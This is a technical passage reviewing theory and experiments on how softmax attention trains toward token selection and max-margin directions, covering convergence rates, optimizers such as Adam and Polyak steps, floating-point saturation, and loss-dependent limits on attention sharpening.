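$W_{\text{mm}}$ is the only matrix of its norm or smaller that gives every optimal token a gap of at least 1. So unless the direction of $W_t$ has nearly converged, at least one input has a gap below 1 when $W_t$ is rescaled to that norm. Each input contributes to the gradient in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of its optimal token. Once the norm of $W_t$ is large, inputs with sufficiently larger gaps have $p$ so close to 1 that their contributions are exponentially smaller. The inputs with small gaps then dominate the gradient, and widening their gaps turns $W_t$ toward the max-margin direction.

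This argument would fail if attention for an input in the first group had concentrated on the wrong token, because $p(1-p)$ is also tiny when $p$ is near 0. Near-orthogonality prevents this by ensuring that each input's update has little effect on the others, so an optimal token's probability never falls below its starting value or $1/T$, whichever is smaller. The two-input counterexample of Tarzanagh and colleagues therefore can't occur.

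The exponent 3/4 looks like a by-product of the algebra. At norm $R$, the proof allows a relative error $\epsilon$ in each step's direction if $R$ is at least of order $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$. It then replaces the logarithm with a cube root. Since the norm is proportional to $t$, this gives $\epsilon$ of order $t^{-3/4}$. The accumulated errors grow like $t^{1/4}$, and dividing them by the norm gives the stated rate. Keeping the logarithm would reduce the shortfall in correlation to about $(\log t)^2/t$.

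### Checking the distance and the constants

Vasudeva and colleagues also restate their theorem as a bound on the distance between the two directions, and this step contains an error. For unit vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\|a - b\|^2 = 2 - 2\langle a, b\rangle.$$

A correlation of at least $1 - Ct^{-3/4}$ therefore implies a distance of at most $\sqrt{2C}\,t^{-3/8}$. The main text gives the rate for the distance as $t^{-3/4}$, but the appendix uses the correct $t^{-3/8}$ when it derives the rate of selection. From a thousand steps to a million, the correct bound shrinks by a factor of about 13, while the main text's rate would shrink it by a factor of about 180.

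The constants matter more than the exponent for a finite run. A very favorable case has one input, ten tokens of length at most 1, $\Lambda = 1$ and $\Upsilon = e$. Even then, the formulas in the appendix give a starting time of about 290 steps and a constant $C$ of at least 1,400. The guaranteed correlation doesn't reach 0.9 until about 350,000 steps, and reaching 0.99 takes more than 20 times as long.

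For selection, the corresponding guarantee is

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-\eta t/(8B^2\Lambda^2)}}.$$

The lemma's bound has the same form as the peak-probability formula for equal competitors, with a gap that grows linearly. In the favorable case with $\eta = 1$, the lemma applies only after about 6 billion steps, but the expression passes 99% after 55. The bound is so close to 1 by the time it applies that it gives no information about the period when selection happens.

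The late start comes from the lemma's proof, which converts the norm into a logit gap only after the direction is very close to the max-margin direction. Attention can select a token with a much less accurate direction, so the actual saturation can come far earlier.

Vasudeva and colleagues also prove that plain gradient descent with a constant step size converges to the same direction under the same assumptions. They bound the shortfall in correlation by $\epsilon + C/\|W_t\|$, but this gives no rate in $t$ because they don't establish how fast the norm grows. If it grows like $\log t$, as in the two-token model, the second term falls only like $1/\log t$.

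### Training the output vector as well

When the output vector changes during training, so do the token scores. Vasudeva and colleagues analyze this case for inputs of two Gaussian tokens, where the optimal token has the larger norm and determines the label. The output vector $v$ and the matrix $W$ both start at zero and take normalized steps, whose lengths shrink like $(t+1)^{-2/3}$ for $v$ and $1/(t+1)$ for $W$. The proof requires shrinking steps because the curvature of the loss is no longer uniformly bounded.

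The training loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-c' t^{1/3}}$ for some constant $c'$, while the norm of $W$ grows only like $\log t$. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the correlation with the max-margin direction is at least

$$1 - \epsilon - \frac{C}{\log t}$$

once $t$ exceeds a starting time of order $\exp(\epsilon^{-4/3})$. With all constants set to one, a tolerance of 0.1 already requires about 2.3 billion steps. A tolerance of 0.05 requires nearly $4 \times 10^{23}$. The theorem's exponent also contains a factor of $100/\eta$, so the real starting times are much later still.

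The starting time also weakens the stated $1/\log t$ rate. At a given $t$, the smallest allowed tolerance is of order $(\log t)^{-3/4}$, which shrinks more slowly than $1/\log t$ and so determines the overall rate. Even with all constants set to one, this tolerance is still 0.14 after a million steps.

The step-size schedule alone limits attention to a logarithmic pace. Steps of length $\eta/(t+1)$ add up to about $\eta \log t$, and the norm can't grow faster than the cumulative step size, so the slowdown can't be attributed to training the output vector.

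The theorem's limit on $\eta$ is even more restrictive. Combined with the schedule, it keeps the logit gap below $(1 + \ln t)/1{,}019$ for any data set that meets the conditions, and the bound is lower still for larger data sets or longer vectors. After a million steps the gap is at most 0.015, so the better of the two tokens gets at most 50.4% of the attention. No feasible run that meets the joint theorem's conditions would therefore approach the limit it describes. The training loss can still become very small, because $v$ can learn to classify the mixture of the two tokens.

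### Selection and direction run on separate clocks

A matrix selects the right token in every input once its direction gives each of those tokens a positive gap and its norm is large enough, even if the direction isn't the max-margin one.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional query vector $u$ is trained on two inputs of two tokens each. The first coordinate of $u$ is the logit gap in the first input, and the second coordinate is the gap in the second. The max-margin direction is then the diagonal. If $u$ has norm 50 and points 30 degrees away from the diagonal, the gaps are 48.3 and 12.9, so the selected token gets more than 99.999% of the attention in both inputs.

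Under gradient flow with the linear loss, the two gaps in this example grow independently, each according to the two-token formula. If the constant $c$ is ten times as large for the first input, because its two tokens differ more in score, the first gap soon exceeds the second by about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and stays ahead by that amount. The direction still converges to the diagonal, but only because this fixed difference shrinks relative to the gaps as they grow.

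| $ct$ for the slower input | Its peak probability | Angle from the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 99% | 11.6° |
| 1,013 | 99.9% | 8.2° |
| 10,017 | 99.99% | 6.3° |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 4.4° |

Between the first row and the last, the probability outside the selected token falls by a factor of 10,000, while the angle falls by a factor of less than three. That probability shrinks like $1/t$ and the angle like $1/\log t$.

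Normalized gradient descent follows essentially the same path as plain gradient descent, but both the selection and the direction converge faster. The score gaps grow linearly with the number of steps, so the unselected probability shrinks exponentially, while the angle to the limiting direction shrinks like one over the number of steps. Attention still comes close to selecting a single token long before the direction settles.

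Attention on a single token in a finite run therefore doesn't show that $W$ is close to its limiting max-margin direction. A high correlation with that direction doesn't show selection either, because attention can stay nearly uniform when the norm of $W$ is small, even if its direction is exactly right.

### Polyak steps, momentum and Adam

Like normalization, the Polyak step size keeps the steps from shrinking. It equals the excess loss divided by twice the squared norm of the gradient. In the two-token model with the linear loss, this raises the gap by $1/(2p)$ per step, so near saturation each additional nine in $p$ (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) takes fewer than five steps. The rule requires the lowest achievable loss, which is easy to calculate in this model but not in a large network.

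Vasudeva and colleagues prove the same $t^{-3/4}$ rate for Polyak steps, but only while every optimal token's probability stays below a fixed ceiling. In their experiments, they cap the learning rate for stability. Once the formula gives a value above the cap, the method becomes plain gradient descent with a constant step, and the slow logarithmic growth returns.

Momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step, provably speeds up convergence in the linear case. According to Vasudeva and colleagues, normalized gradient descent on separable logistic regression converges in direction at about $1/t$, and a version with momentum improves this to about $1/t^2$. Momentum also sped up training of their attention model on synthetic data, but they left a proof for future work.

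Julistiono (2024), in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent*, proved directional convergence for a family of mirror descent methods, which measure the length of a step with a different norm from gradient descent. They converge to a max-margin solution modified to match that norm, at a rate the abstract describes as comparable to that of gradient descent in simpler models. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, showed that the error in squared-error regression falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor set by the sample size, but that result doesn't concern token selection.

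Adam's speed matters most in practice, and it depends on the small constant $\varepsilon$ in Adam's denominator. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) point out in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that for a steady gradient $g$, the size of Adam's step is proportional to $|g|/(|g| + \varepsilon)$. The step stays near full size while the gradient is much larger than $\varepsilon$, then shrinks along with the gradient. Their analysis concerns the output layer, but an attention gradient near saturation also falls like $e^{-D}$. With the usual $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam's steps would start to shrink at a gap $D$ of about 18, when the larger of two attention weights is already 99.999998%. Until then, Adam should behave more like normalized gradient descent than plain gradient descent.

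Adam's running average of squared gradients also limits how fast attention can sharpen. Adam divides each step by the square root of this average, in which old values fade by a factor $\beta_2$ per step. If the gradient shrinks faster than the square root can, the steps shrink too. For a single logit gap with no other influences, this limits sustained growth to about $\tfrac12 \ln(1/\beta_2)$ per step. Each further nine in the attention weight then takes at least 4,600 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and at least 90 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. These are rough estimates for a noiseless gradient. In a large model, gradients from other examples keep the average higher, so the steps for an already saturated input would be smaller.

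### Rounding to exactly 1

A computed attention probability can equal exactly 1 because computers store numbers with limited precision. Standard softmax implementations subtract the largest logit before exponentiating. With two tokens, the top token then contributes exactly 1 to the denominator and the other contributes $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the gap between their logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so the top token's probability is computed as exactly 1 once $D$ exceeds about 16.6.

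Barron and colleagues give the threshold as 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. With $T-1$ equal competitors instead of one, the threshold rises by $\ln(T-1)$. A two-token probability that rounds to 1 in bfloat16 may be only 99.6%, so a measured value of exactly 1 is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the calculation.

In the two-token model, plain gradient flow reaches the bfloat16 threshold at $ct$ of about 260 and the 32-bit threshold at about 17 million. In the two-input example above, the direction is still about 4 degrees from its limit when the faster input reaches a gap of 16.6. Rounding can therefore interfere with training well before the direction has converged.

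Exact saturation removes the gradient in stages. Barron and colleagues show that in a standard softmax, the winning logit's derivative becomes exactly zero at the threshold, while the losing logits' derivatives stay nonzero until their exponentials underflow, at a gap of about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic. Training can still lower the losing logits, but it no longer raises the winning one. In attention, the update to $W$ therefore loses the part that involves the winning token's vector. With two orthogonal token vectors of equal length, the remaining update points 45 degrees away from the correct one.

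Under plain gradient descent, the weights may stop moving earlier because of rounding in the weights themselves. A 32-bit weight near 1 stays the same when the update is smaller than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of about $e^{-D}$, updates fall below that size once the gap $D$ reaches around 12. $W$ then stops changing in practice, although the exact gradient isn't zero.

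The best-documented case of rounding stopping learning is in the output layer, where softmax turns the final logits into class probabilities. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. In each pass through the training data, they counted the examples for which the sum of exponentials rounded to the correct class's exponential. This rounding, which they call softmax collapse, makes the loss and the correct class's gradient exactly zero.

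Accuracy on unseen sums stopped improving when collapse began, which happened earlier with 32-bit softmax calculations than with 64-bit ones. To test the cause, Prieto and colleagues set the correct class's gradient to zero, and accuracy stopped improving in much the same way.

The output softmax collapses through a process that resembles the growth of $\|W\|$ in attention. After the networks classified every training example correctly, their gradients aligned closely with a direction that only scales up the logits, usually by enlarging the weights along their current direction, as in logistic regression on separable data. The parallel is only partial, because these experiments measured collapse in the output softmax, not in the attention heads. Barron and colleagues also note that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

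Rounding can also cause problems inside attention, but the documented failure has a different mechanism. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a GPT-2 model whose loss exploded after several thousand training steps in bfloat16. They traced the failure to flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing attention, and specifically to rows where two or more tokens tied for the highest logit.

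Subtracting the largest logit gives each token tied for the largest logit an unnormalized value of exactly 1. When the corresponding entries of the value vectors were mostly negative, the rounding errors in their sum had the same sign and accumulated in the weights. Training became stable when Qiu and Yao changed the subtraction so that tied tokens got values below 1. This failure can occur without attention selecting a single token, since two tied tokens each have at most half the attention probability.

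## Training problems in which attention stops short of one token

The rates above assume that a larger logit gap always lowers the loss, which is true when the values are fixed and each input has one best token. In other problems, finite weights reach the lowest possible loss. Gradient descent can settle at those weights, and the logit gaps then stop growing. Whether such weights exist depends on the loss, the data and which other parts of the model are being trained.

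### Training the value vectors

A layer that has to output a vector in a given direction can put all its attention on one token whose value vector points that way, or spread its attention evenly over tokens whose value vectors average to that direction. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) asked in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* which of these solutions gradient flow finds. Their model has one target vector $\beta_*$, $T$ trainable value vectors $v_i$ and $T$ logits $z_i$. They train the logits directly instead of through a key-query matrix.

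The score of token $i$ is $\gamma_i = \beta_*^\top v_i$, and $\bar\gamma = \sum_j p_j\gamma_j$ is the average score under the current attention. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-\bar\gamma})$, with a slope of size $h = 1/(1+e^{\bar\gamma})$. Changing $v_i$ changes $\bar\gamma$ in proportion to $p_i\beta_*$, and changing $z_i$ changes it in proportion to $p_i(\gamma_i - \bar\gamma)$, by the softmax Jacobian. Gradient flow therefore gives

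$$\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt} = h\,\|\beta_*\|^2\,p_i, \qquad \frac{dz_i}{dt} = h\,p_i\,(\gamma_i - \bar\gamma).$$

(The preprint's main text has a minus sign in front of both right-hand sides, which would make the loss rise. The derivation in its appendix has the correct signs.)

According to the first equation, tokens with more attention improve their scores faster. According to the second, tokens with above-average scores gain attention. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$, the feedback between the two looks like this, with $A = \sum_k e^{z_k}$:

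$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{-z_j} - e^{-z_i}\big) = \frac{h}{A}(\gamma_i - \gamma_j), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\gamma_i - \gamma_j) = h\,\|\beta_*\|^2\,(p_i - p_j).$$

If attention starts out uniform and token $i$ has the higher score, the first equation gives $i$ the higher logit. Under the second equation, its lead in score then grows, which raises its logit further. Neither the difference in score nor the difference in logit can return to zero, so the tokens keep their initial ranking and every difference in score keeps growing. Varre and colleagues call this growth "repulsion".

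Let token 1 have the highest initial score and let $\delta$ be the smallest initial difference between any two scores. For a target of length one, Varre and colleagues prove that every other token satisfies

$$\frac{p_j(t)}{p_1(t)} \le \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\delta}{T}\,G(t)}, \qquad G(t) = \int_0^t h\,ds.$$

Under the logistic loss, $h$ falls roughly like $1/t$, so $G$ grows like $\log t$ and attention ends up on token 1 alone.

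Token 1 gets the most attention only because of its random initial values. Any of the value vectors could have learned the target, and the loss would also go to zero if attention stayed uniform. In Tarzanagh and colleagues' model, by contrast, attention has to select a token because nothing else can lower the loss. So the token a head concentrates on isn't necessarily a useful one.

### What selection costs when the values train too

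Varre and colleagues don't solve the two-token case, but it has a simple exact solution. Let $L$ be the difference in score and $D$ the logit gap. Dividing the equation for $L$ by the one for $D$ removes both $h$ and time, and integrating from uniform attention gives

$$L^2 = \delta^2 + 2\,\|\beta_*\|^2\,(\cosh D - 1).$$

The score difference therefore has to reach about $\|\beta_*\|/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to leave only a small probability $\epsilon$ on the losing token. The table uses a target of length one and initial scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The last column is for normalized gradient descent with steps of length 0.01.

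| Peak probability | Difference in score | Gradient flow time | Normalized steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 | 30 | 360 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 42,000 | 1,100 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | about $10^{14}$ | 3,300 |

With fixed values and $c = 1$, reaching even 99.9% took only about 1,000 units of time. Training the values makes selection far slower because the selected token's value vector keeps growing, which lowers the loss and shrinks the gradient on the logits. The logit gap eventually grows like $2\ln\ln t$, so this model predicts that under plain gradient descent the gap goes to infinity but stays small in any realistic run.

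Normalized gradient descent reduces this slowdown. The losing token's probability falls roughly as one over the square of the number of steps, which is still slower than the exponential fall with fixed values.

The general bound is much too loose to show any of this. In the two-token example, it guarantees 99% only once $G$ reaches 196, at a time beyond $10^{80}$, while the exact solution reaches 99% at $G \approx 11.6$. An appendix to the preprint improves the bound on each losing token's probability to order $1/(\log t)^2$, which matches the exact two-token rate.

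Varre and colleagues also extend the model to many queries that share the same value vectors and target. Every query then selects the same token. They suggest that this may be how attention sinks arise, which are tokens that receive most of a head's attention regardless of their relevance.

Unlike this model, real layers compute every value vector with one shared matrix, so improving one token's value also changes the others. The proof also requires the gradient to always point along $\beta_*$, which is generally false when the target output varies with the input, as it does in real layers.

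### Squared loss and other normalizers

Under squared loss, the same model has to output $\beta_*$ exactly. Varre and colleagues initialize the value vectors at zero and the logits at slightly different values. The two coupled equations still hold, but the factor $h$ is now $1 - \bar\gamma/\|\beta_*\|^2$, the fraction of the target not yet learned.

That fraction falls exponentially, because any attention pattern can fit the target once the value vectors have adapted to that pattern. $G$ therefore approaches a finite limit instead of growing like $\log t$, and the logits stop changing. Tokens that start ahead still gain attention, but generally not all of it.

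How far attention sharpens depends on the length of the target. Suppose two tokens start with a logit gap of 0.5, which gives the leading one 62% of the attention. In the exact solution, that token's share ends at about 67% for a target of length 1 and about 98.7% for a target of length 10. Training with a finite limit can therefore concentrate more attention on one token than a long but unfinished run toward a one-token limit.

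Slower fitting also leads to more sharpening, because the logits have longer to move before the error disappears. Varre and colleagues expect this in ill-conditioned regression, where the error shrinks quickly in some directions and slowly in others, and their simulations match this expectation.

Softmax sharpens attention in this model because it measures each token's score against the average. If each logit instead passes through its own sigmoid, with no division by a total, the average drops out of the equation, and two tokens with positive scores can both gain attention. Varre and colleagues didn't see attention converge to one token with sigmoid or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), under either loss.

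Other normalizers keep the competition. Dividing $f(z_i)$ by $\sum_j f(z_j)$ for an increasing function $f$ gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = h\,\frac{f'(z_i)}{\sum_j f(z_j)}\,(\gamma_i - \bar\gamma),$$

and the initial order of the tokens is still permanent under the logistic loss. Whether one token takes everything depends on $f$. In the simulations it did with $f(x) = x^2$ but not with $f(x) = x$. A likely reason is that the slope of $x^2$ vanishes at zero, so a losing logit can settle there with no attention. With $f(x) = x$, nothing stops a losing logit from going below zero, where its share of the attention becomes negative.

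### When squared loss has no finite perfect fit

Attention trained with squared loss doesn't always stop short of one token. In the minimal model of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the query is a copy of one context token, and the correct output is the token right after the match. Training changes only $W$. The value matrix is fixed, so the layer can output only mixtures of the context tokens.

Let $p$ be the probability on the correct token, $y$ its vector and $m$ the average of the other tokens, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. The error in the output is then

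$$r = (1-p)\,(m - y).$$

The point $m$ lies in the convex hull of the other tokens, the set of all their weighted averages. If $y$ is outside this hull, $m - y$ can't be zero, so the error approaches zero only as $p$ approaches 1, and no finite $W$ makes $p$ equal 1. If $y$ is inside the hull, a mixture of the other tokens can produce exactly the right output. For example, if the correct token is at 1 on a line and the other two are at 0 and 2, equal attention to the other two gives zero error.

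For independent Gaussian tokens with at least $T-1$ coordinates, the target is outside the hull of the other tokens with probability one, because the averages of so few tokens cannot fill the space.

Besides convergence to the max-margin direction, the paper's theorem gives the growth of the norm. After $t$ steps,

$$\|W\| \sim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat W\|\,\log t,$$

where $\hat W$ is the max-margin solution for the matching tokens. Cross-entropy on the position of the match would give the same growth without the factor of one half.

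Two tokens are enough to see where the half comes from. With squared loss, the loss is proportional to $(1-p)^2$. Its slope with respect to the logit gap $D$ contains one factor of $1-p$ from the error and another from the softmax, so

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = c\,p\,(1-p)^2 \approx c\,e^{-2D},$$

which gives $D \approx \frac12\ln(2ct)$. The gradient falls with the square of the error, so each additional nine takes about 100 times as much training as the one before, compared with 10 times under the linear loss. Integrating exactly, the peak reaches 90% at $ct$ of about 72, 99% at about 5,200 and 99.9% at about 502,000.

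The theorem has nine conditions, in three groups:

- **The data.** Some $W$ must give every matching token a positive logit gap, and the targets must lie outside the hulls. Within each input, the differences between the wrong tokens and the target must all point into a common half-space, in the sense that any two have a positive dot product. The constraints that are tight for $\hat W$ must also be linearly independent.
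- **Successful training.** The loss must go to zero, and the squared gradient norms must have a finite sum.
- **A stable end phase.** The wrong tokens with the smallest gaps under $\hat W$ must come to dominate the remaining attention. The coefficients in the gradient must settle quickly enough, and the interactions between the tight constraints must mostly push $W$ back toward the predicted path.

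The half-space condition is there because raising a wrong token's logit can reduce the squared loss if that token's vector moves the mixture toward the target. When the condition holds, every wrong token's logit falls relative to the correct one once the error is small.

For Gaussian tokens, the geometric conditions are more likely to hold as the vectors get longer relative to the number of inputs and tokens. The other two groups of conditions concern the training run itself. The paper checks them on one run but doesn't prove that gradient descent satisfies them. The theorem therefore describes where a run goes if it meets the conditions, but doesn't establish how often runs meet them.

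The finite limit that Varre and colleagues found for squared loss is consistent with the results here. In their model, the value vectors can adapt until almost any attention pattern fits the target, so perfect fits exist at finite logits. In the match-and-copy model, the values are fixed and only the correct token gives the right output.

The theorem also covers only queries that are exact copies of their match. In the full benchmark the query can be a noisy version of its match, so more than one token may plausibly be the match. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then an average over these candidates, weighted by how likely each one is. A layer that makes this prediction has to leave some attention on every candidate, which requires finite logit gaps.

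### Next tokens that conflict

Text is also ambiguous in this way, since the same context can continue in several ways. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, studied what one attention layer learns from such data. The query is the last input token, and the correct next token always appears somewhere in the input. A fixed output layer computes the total attention probability on copies of the correct token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that total.

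For each possible last token, Li and colleagues draw a graph. Every training example adds arrows from its correct next token to the tokens in its input. If arrows lead from A to B and back, possibly through other tokens, the two belong to the same group. If they lead only from A to B, A has strict priority over B.

Suppose, for example, that the input always contains A, B and C, with C last. The next token is A in three quarters of the examples and B in the rest. A and B then form a group with priority over C. The average loss is

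$$-\tfrac34\ln p_A - \tfrac14\ln p_B,$$

which is lowest at $p_A = 0.75$, $p_B = 0.25$ and $p_C = 0$. The gap between A and B therefore settles at $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, while their gaps over C grow forever.

Li and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Under their assumptions the loss is convex in $W$, and gradient descent from any starting point approaches

$$W(t) \approx C(t)\,W_{\text{svm}} + W_{\text{fin}}, \qquad C(t) \to \infty.$$

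The first part, $W_{\text{svm}}$, selects a group of tokens. It is the smallest matrix that gives tokens in the same group equal logits and gives a token with strict priority over another a logit at least 1 higher. The second part, $W_{\text{fin}}$, is finite and determines how attention is divided within each group. If no token has strict priority over any other, $W_{\text{svm}}$ is zero and the weights don't diverge. If every group has just one token, attention again selects a single distinct token.

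Because of this decomposition, the limiting direction identifies the group but not the probabilities within it. In the example, $W/\|W\|$ approaches a matrix that gives A and B equal logits, which on its own would split attention evenly. The actual split of 75% to 25% comes entirely from $W_{\text{fin}}$, whose contribution to $W/\|W\|$ vanishes as $\|W\|$ grows.

The choice of loss hardly matters when each input has one best token, but it can determine whether attention selects a single token when the targets conflict. Logarithmic loss keeps $p_B$ above 0, because the examples where B is correct would otherwise have infinite loss. Linear loss stays finite at $p_B = 0$, and its average in the example, $-\frac34 p_A - \frac14 p_B$, is lowest when A has all the attention.

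The logistic loss applied to the same probabilities also favors A alone. Its slope shrinks in magnitude only from 0.5 to 0.27 as the probability rises from 0 to 1, which is too little to offset a three-to-one majority. A squared loss on the correct token's probability, $(1-p)^2$, restores the split of 75% to 25%.

Li and colleagues prove a similar decomposition for a wider class of decreasing losses, but only for the matrices that minimize the loss under a norm limit, as that limit goes to infinity. They also assume that the minimizers for the finite part stay bounded, which excludes the linear and logistic cases just described. With other losses or more general output layers, gradient descent can instead reach locally optimal directions, as it did in their experiments.

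Their assumptions also mean that all the uncertainty in a prediction must come from attention. The fixed output layer copies the attention probabilities, so the model can divide probability between A and B only by attending to both. With a trained output layer, the model could attend to one informative token and still predict 75% and 25%. The assumed alignment between the output layer and the tokens also requires token vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but language models have vocabularies many times larger than that.

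### An output layer that learns faster

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the output layer together with attention in a one-layer next-token model. It assumes that the output layer learns much faster than attention, the inputs are very long, and the model has no information about token positions. Each next token comes with its own typical mix of context tokens. A context token is distinct if it appears with only one next token and common if it appears with several.

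Starting from uniform attention, distinct tokens gain logits and, in the case of a single common token, that token loses them. Among the distinct tokens for one next token, the most frequent one pulls ahead. If $l_0$ is that token and $l$ is another, with total attention $c_{l_0}$ and $c_l$ over all their copies, then

$$\frac{c_{l_0}(t)^2}{c_l(t)^2} - 1 = \left(\frac{c_{l_0}(0)^2}{c_l(0)^2} - 1\right)\chi(t), \qquad \chi(t) = e^{2(z_{l_0}(t) - z_{l_0}(0))}.$$

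For instance, if one token starts with twice as much attention as another, the squared ratio of their attention is 4. When $\chi$ reaches 10, the squared ratio is 31, so the first token has about 5.6 times as much attention as the second.

The growth of $\chi$ slows sharply after about

$$t_0 \approx \frac{2K\ln M}{\eta_Y}$$

steps, where $K$ is the number of next tokens, $M$ the vocabulary size and $\eta_Y$ the learning rate of the output layer. By then the output layer predicts the next tokens well, and its shrinking error leaves little gradient for attention. Before the slowdown, $\chi$ can grow like a power of $t$. Afterwards it grows no faster than $\ln t$.

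With $K = 10$, $M = 1{,}000$ and $\eta_Y = 0.5$, $t_0$ is about 276 steps. Over the next 276,000 steps, the theorem's upper bound on $\chi$ rises by a factor of at most about 1.7. An attention pattern that changes this slowly would appear to have converged in almost any experiment.

The abstract describes the outcome as a nearly fixed combination of tokens in which no single token gets all the attention. In the paper's formula, however, the leading token's logit still goes to infinity, roughly like $\ln\ln t$, and the gradient never becomes exactly zero. Sharpening therefore slows down enormously before attention selects one token, but the formula puts no finite limit on it. The formula is a rough estimate that assumes a single common token, the same query for every example and nearly constant normalization factors.

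The learning rates influence how sharp attention is when it slows down. For a fixed attention learning rate, a faster output layer brings the slowdown forward and leaves attention more spread out. The two-token model with trained values behaves the same way. If the values learn at rate $\eta_v$ and the logits at rate $\eta_z$, the exact solution becomes

$$L^2 = \delta^2 + 2\,\frac{\eta_v}{\eta_z}\,\|\beta_*\|^2\,(\cosh D - 1),$$

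so faster value learning means a smaller logit gap for the same difference in score. In both models, the rest of the network can lower the loss before attention has finished selecting.

| Setting | Growth of the attention weights or logits | Where attention ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trained values, logistic loss (Varre and colleagues) | Without limit, with a gap like $2\ln\ln t$ for two tokens | On the token with the highest initial score |
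| Trained values, squared loss (Varre and colleagues) | Finite | On a mixture, sharper than at the start |
| Fixed values, squared loss, target outside the hull (*Gaussian Match-and-Copy*) | Without limit, with a norm like $\frac12\log t$ | On the correct token, if training succeeds and stabilizes |
| Conflicting next tokens, log loss (Li and colleagues) | Without limit between groups, finite within them | On a fixed mixture within the top group |
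| Fast output layer, cross-entropy (Tian and colleagues) | Without limit, at most like $\ln\ln t$ after the slowdown | On one token in the limit, but on a nearly frozen mixture in realistic runs |

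## Controlled training runs on small models

Training can increase the norm of $W$, concentrate attention on one token, and turn $W$ toward a max-margin direction, and any of these can happen without the others. Most experiments track the norm and the attention probabilities, which are easy to log. Checking the direction takes more work because it requires solving the margin problem for the training data and computing the cosine similarity between the solution and the trained weights.

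### Norm and selection in one-layer runs

Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a query vector $u$ on a few inputs with two-dimensional keys. They used normalized steps of length 0.1 in one run and plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate of 1 in another. The average peak probability reached 1 sooner with normalized steps. With the constant rate, the norm of $u$ leveled off.

A norm that looks flat on a plot can still be growing without bound, because logarithmic growth would look flat next to a normalized run. The plotted probability is the largest in each input, regardless of which token has it, so a value of 1 shows that attention selected a single token but not whether that token was the best one.

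Vasudeva and colleagues trained the attention weights $W$ on 20 synthetic inputs and tracked the probability assigned to the optimal token. Each input had six tokens, each a vector of 100 numbers, and the output vector was fixed. With normalized steps, the norm of $W$ grew faster, the optimal token's probability rose faster, and $W$ aligned with the max-margin direction faster than with plain gradient descent, and Polyak steps were faster still.

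It is hard to tell how much normalization itself helped, because the learning rates differ so much. The plain run used a rate of 0.25, while the normalized run used 0.025 divided by the gradient's norm, capped at 100. Once the gradient's norm fell below 0.00025, the normalized run became plain gradient descent with a learning rate 400 times that of the plain run. The two curves should nearly coincide when plotted against cumulative step size, since both methods follow almost the same path when steps are small.

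These runs do support the theorem in one respect, because the behavior it predicts appeared even though the data violate its near-orthogonality condition by a wide margin. For 20 inputs of six tokens, the condition allows an overlap of about 1/1,300 of a token's squared length (with $\Upsilon = e$), while random vectors with 100 entries typically overlap by about a tenth. The condition is therefore probably much stricter than it needs to be.

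For joint training of $W$ and the output vector, Vasudeva and colleagues used ten inputs of two tokens, again with 100 numbers per token. All the alternatives were faster than plain gradient descent, and Polyak steps were the fastest. But the normalized runs omitted the shrinking factors that the joint theorem requires in the step sizes, which would have kept attention close to uniform. The theorem's condition on dimension would also require more than 5 million numbers per token if its unknown constant were one. The experiment therefore tests a more practical algorithm that the theorem doesn't cover.

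### Runs that measure the direction

The largest set of direction measurements comes from Tarzanagh and colleagues, who ran 1,000 random trials for each of several dimensions between 2 and 500. Each trial had four inputs of six tokens. They drew the tokens and the output vector at random from the unit sphere, chose the labels by coin flip and took 1,000 normalized steps of length 1.

In two dimensions, many runs ended without attention saturating. A single two-dimensional query vector has little freedom to rank good tokens first in all four inputs, so a mixture of tokens can give a lower loss than any selection. In higher dimensions, attention usually saturated and more often selected the best token in every input.

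Among the saturated runs, the cosine between $u$ and the max-margin direction averaged 0.997, an angle of about 4.4 degrees. In the earlier two-input example, plain gradient flow didn't get that close until $ct = 1{,}000{,}000$. The trials therefore support the predicted endpoint, but they used an optimizer that Theorem 3 doesn't cover and that gets there far sooner than plain gradient descent would.

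After each run finished, Tarzanagh and colleagues noted which tokens had the highest attention probabilities and solved the margin problem for those tokens. This comparison tests whether $u$ takes the max-margin direction for the tokens it selects, but not whether the selection could have been predicted from the data and the starting point.

In under 1% of the problems, attention had saturated after 1,000 steps on tokens that weren't locally optimal, contrary to the prediction. At least one selected token in each of these problems had a neighbor with a higher score. The difference in score was usually tiny, and Tarzanagh and colleagues suggest that gradient descent needed more steps to separate the two tokens. The prediction about direction held even in these cases, with an average cosine above 0.99 with the max-margin direction for the selected tokens.

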